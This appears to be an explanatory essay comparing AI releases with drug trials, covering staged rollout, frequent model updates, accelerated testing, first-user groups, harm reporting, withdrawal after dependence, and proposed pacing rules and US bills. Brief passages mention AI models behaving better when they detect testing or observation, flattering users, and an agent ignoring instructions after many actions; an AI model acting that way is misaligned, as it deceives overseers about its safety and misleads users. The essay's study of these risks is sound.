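A trial of an AI hiring tool at one employer in ten would find that almost everyone the tool wrongly rejected soon got a job elsewhere. That result would be correct, but it wouldn't show what would happen if every employer used the tool. Medicine also has harms that grow as more people use a treatment, such as antibiotic resistance, but drug trials aren't designed to detect them.

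A better design would expose a few places fully and leave others unexposed. The malaria pilot did this with areas of about 100,000 people, and a government could in principle let all employers in some towns use a screening tool while other towns wait. People who apply for jobs in other towns, and firms that hire nationally, would blur the comparison. The design also gives up some protection, since everyone in the chosen towns is exposed to the full effect, but it limits the damage to those towns. That is much better than discovering the problem after the tool is in use nationwide.

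### A product that keeps changing

Drug manufacturers try to make each batch match the last, so old safety records apply to new patients. AI Now contrasts drugs, which it treats as fixed objects, with AI systems, which change with their software and data. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. If a new version arrives every five months and users always switch, nobody uses one version long enough to reveal a harm that takes six months of use to appear.

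The intervals may get shorter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Whether findings about an old model apply to its successor depends on what causes the harm. If people lose a skill because an assistant does the work for them, any capable version will have that effect, and time spent with different versions adds up. If the harm comes from one version's tendency to flatter people, the next version may flatter them more or not at all.

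Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an old version harms 1 user in 1,000. It follows 3,000 users for long enough for the harm to appear and finds no case, which lowers the chance to about 1.2%. A new version then replaces the old one. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the two versions match in whatever determines the harm, and that the old record is irrelevant if they don't. The chance that the new version causes the harm is then 0.5 × 1.2% + 0.5 × 20%, or about 11%. Even following a million users of the old version could not bring it below 10%. If the developer were 90% sure that the versions match, the chance would be about 3%, so research into why a model behaves as it does could be more useful than a larger study.

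Evidence of harm carries over from one AI model to the next more easily than evidence of safety. When a harm is discovered in a retired model, testers know what to look for in the next one, even if they are not sure it is there.

Medical regulators already face this problem with devices that contain AI. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 of them by January 2026. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, explains that the FDA can clear an updated device because it is substantially equivalent to the previous version. Small differences can add up over several updates, which lawyers call predicate creep. If each update has a 90% chance of preserving some safe behaviour, the chance that five updates all preserve it is 59%. Differences between separate products can be larger. For example, the maker of one AI system for brain CT scans relied on its equivalence to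 a system for breast MRI scans.

The FDA is also introducing plans in which a company states in advance what it will change and how it will test each change. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same. A similar plan could support a leading cohort for a general model. The developer would keep the cohort on one version and make only the changes listed in the plan, such as security fixes. But the cohort would soon be using an outdated model, and many members would probably want to leave.

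Even if the software were frozen, its performance could change with the conditions in which it is used. Price describes tools for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that became much less accurate when Covid changed the mix of hospital patients in 2020. A language model's answers also depend on the documents and messages a user has given it. Li and colleagues therefore want developers to report which settings they tested, including whether the model could remember earlier sessions.

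### Speeding up the machine and waiting for the person

Enrolling more patients in a drug trial cannot substitute for following them for longer. AI testers can find some late faults sooner by running the system more intensively, because those faults depend on how much work a machine has done rather than how much time has passed. For example, a burner that wears out after 100,000 switches lasts about 18 months in a building, but would wear out in under 12 days on a test bench that switches it every ten seconds.

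The same can be true of software. Suppose an AI agent begins to ignore its instructions after 10,000 actions in one task. A customer whose agent takes 30 actions a day would see the fault after 11 months. A tester who ran the agent at one action every 20 seconds would see it in a little over two days. But the tester has to lengthen a single run, because a thousand copies taking ten actions each would perform 10,000 actions without any of them reaching the fault.

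Nobody can speed up a person's loneliness or loss of skill in this way. Li and colleagues accept that simulated users can help explore how a system behaves over many sessions, but point out that simulated distress does not show what happens to people. The human studies they discuss are short, and more participants would not make up for that. A three-week study reported that repeated use of a flattering AI affected where people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. Another study is the four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Its updated report found no significant effect of the conversation types researchers assigned.

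### Who goes first

Many of the first users of the restricted models of 2026 were security engineers and business customers, and later users may react quite differently. Suppose an assistant harms 1 in 100 teenagers who confide in it for a year, and no adults. If the first 3,000 users include only 30 such teenagers, there is a 26% chance that at least one will be harmed. With 300, the chance is 95%.

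A developer that hosts a model could choose a better first group than most drug trials have, for example by drawing names at random from everyone who wants access. Asking teenagers to join a study of whether the assistant harms teenagers is harder to justify, and would require consent from them and their parents and a real prospect that the assistant would help them. But releasing the assistant to all teenagers at once exposes many more of them without anyone monitoring the effects.

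The results also have to be broken down by type of user. Li and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents, worse mood in others and little difference in the rest. If an assistant makes nine users in ten slightly less lonely, by 0.3 points on some scale, and the tenth lonelier by 2 points, the average still improves. Developers of medical AI often omit such breakdowns. Price cites a study of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third of them had reported results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

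Unlike a drug, an AI system may behave better when it detects that somebody is testing or watching it, so a clean record in a closely watched group may not hold elsewhere.

### Noticing gradual harm

Medical AI already has a system for reporting harm, but its record is poor. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports in the FDA's database of medical device problems, while doctors and patients have no duty to report. Price describes a study of the reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that 98% of the reports concerned just five devices. Most reports described the fault only as a malfunction. Nearly a third of all device reports arrive late, usually by more than six months.

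Among recalls of AI devices, 43.4% came within a year of clearance. A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault, and people notice fast, obvious faults first. We therefore can't infer from this figure that the system catches problems quickly, or estimate how many slow harms it has missed.

Price wants hospitals to share routine data on how well AI performs, as well as reports of errors. This would help researchers find late harm, because they need to know what normal performance looks like to see a gradual decline. The main obstacle is money, since insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring and a hospital gets little in return for sharing what it learns.

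Gradual harm from a chatbot would be even harder to report, because every reply may look acceptable. Li and colleagues want users to be able to report a series of conversations without picking out one offending sentence. They also want developers of personal advisers and companions to provide evidence about sustained use when deciding whether to deploy them. Privacy concerns, which they also raise, limit how far this can go, because a company that looks for slow changes in people's moods has to keep and study very personal records. Regular questionnaires for a few thousand volunteers would intrude on far fewer people than monitoring everyone.

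### Stopping once people depend on it

Switching off a hosted model is quick, but ending its use safely may be harder. In medicine, stopping natalizumab or clozapine harmed some patients.

Suppose ten clerks at an insurer handle 200 claims a day. With an AI system, six can do the same work, so the insurer lets four go. If the developer later withdraws the system, the remaining six can handle only 120 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 80 a day. The insurer and its customers then have a strong reason to oppose withdrawal. AI Now found that the FDA's power to recall products weakens once they are in commercial use, and this kind of dependence would weaken it further.

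Staged exposure helps here indirectly, because while only a few insurers use the system, the others still have their trained clerks and old procedures. A regulator could also require the first insurers to keep enough staff to return to the old procedures, although that would remove much of the saving that made the system attractive. If a worrying result appears, the developer can begin by refusing new customers, which protects everyone who has not started using the system without interrupting anyone's work.

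### The cost of waiting

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for a slowdown, but he also gives a personal reason against delay. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it does, a year's delay could mean a great many deaths. Gans, who argues for speed, adds that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

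As a rough calculation, suppose 10 million people would use a new assistant during a six-month wait, and each would gain £50 from it, so that waiting costs £500 million. If there is a 5% chance that the assistant does lasting harm to 1 user in 1,000, immediate release would harm 500 people on average. The wait then costs £1 million for each person it protects, assuming that the first group reveals the harm in time. If the chance is 20%, the cost falls to £250,000. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to wait if one thinks late harm is much more likely than the other does.

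Li and colleagues propose matching the evidence required to the system's role, which would reduce the burden of the hedge. Developers would not have to rule out every long-term harm before release, and they could try reversible safeguards while better evidence comes in. This seems right for most products. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, because one person may use the same release as a calculator and another as a confidant. The developer could still stage features separately, for example by limiting long-term memory to an initial group for a year before releasing it more widely.

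The burden of waiting also falls unevenly. In the malaria pilot, a random draw decided which areas waited. When a company picks its own first customers, the others may lose business while they wait, without the chance at early access that a draw would have given them.

### How long the proposed waits are

The waits now under discussion for AI have a different purpose from the medical ones. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs and called for compulsory testing of the most advanced models. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones in turn. Amodei fears that this could move too fast for anyone to control. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build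 the technology first.

Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, though it may extend the period, and links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The short delay was very useful, but for work that gives quick results.

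| Harm in medicine | Time to appear | Would it show within 14 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune reactions to CAR-T therapy | Days or weeks | Often | Yes |
| Brain disease from natalizumab | Mostly after two years | No | No |
| Severe dengue after Dengvaxia | About two years after the first dose | No | No |
| Blood cancer after Skysona | 14 months to ten years | No | No |

Most of the natalizumab cases appeared after two years, and even 90 days is only about an eighth of that. AI systems may cause harm sooner than drugs do. The GPT-4o update's flattery became obvious within days, but nobody knows how long the slower effects take to appear.

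Anthropic's wait would not reveal such effects even if it were longer, because it limits only the company's own research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment to wait 14 days before applying a new model to research on improving future ones. Anthropic can still release the model to the public during that time. Häggström also thinks the wait is far too short for its own purpose, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The longer delay would be enough to learn something about users too, if anyone were following them.

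*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This approval could support staged exposure if the regulator granted it for a limited number of users and a fixed period, then examined what had happened to them. A simple yes-or-no decision would have the same gap as Europe's conditional approval of medicines, which lets all eligible patients start at once.

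The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. This could give companies a reason to care about people who don't use their models. The act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Such a limit could make each version last longer, giving researchers more time to study it, but it would not limit how many people use it.

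Two of the bill's other terms suit sudden harm better than slow harm. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents and would let the government stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". If an assistant gradually left some of its users unable to work without it, there might be no single incident to report. The damage would be serious by the time it was plain, but a company could argue that a danger that takes two years to develop is not immediate.
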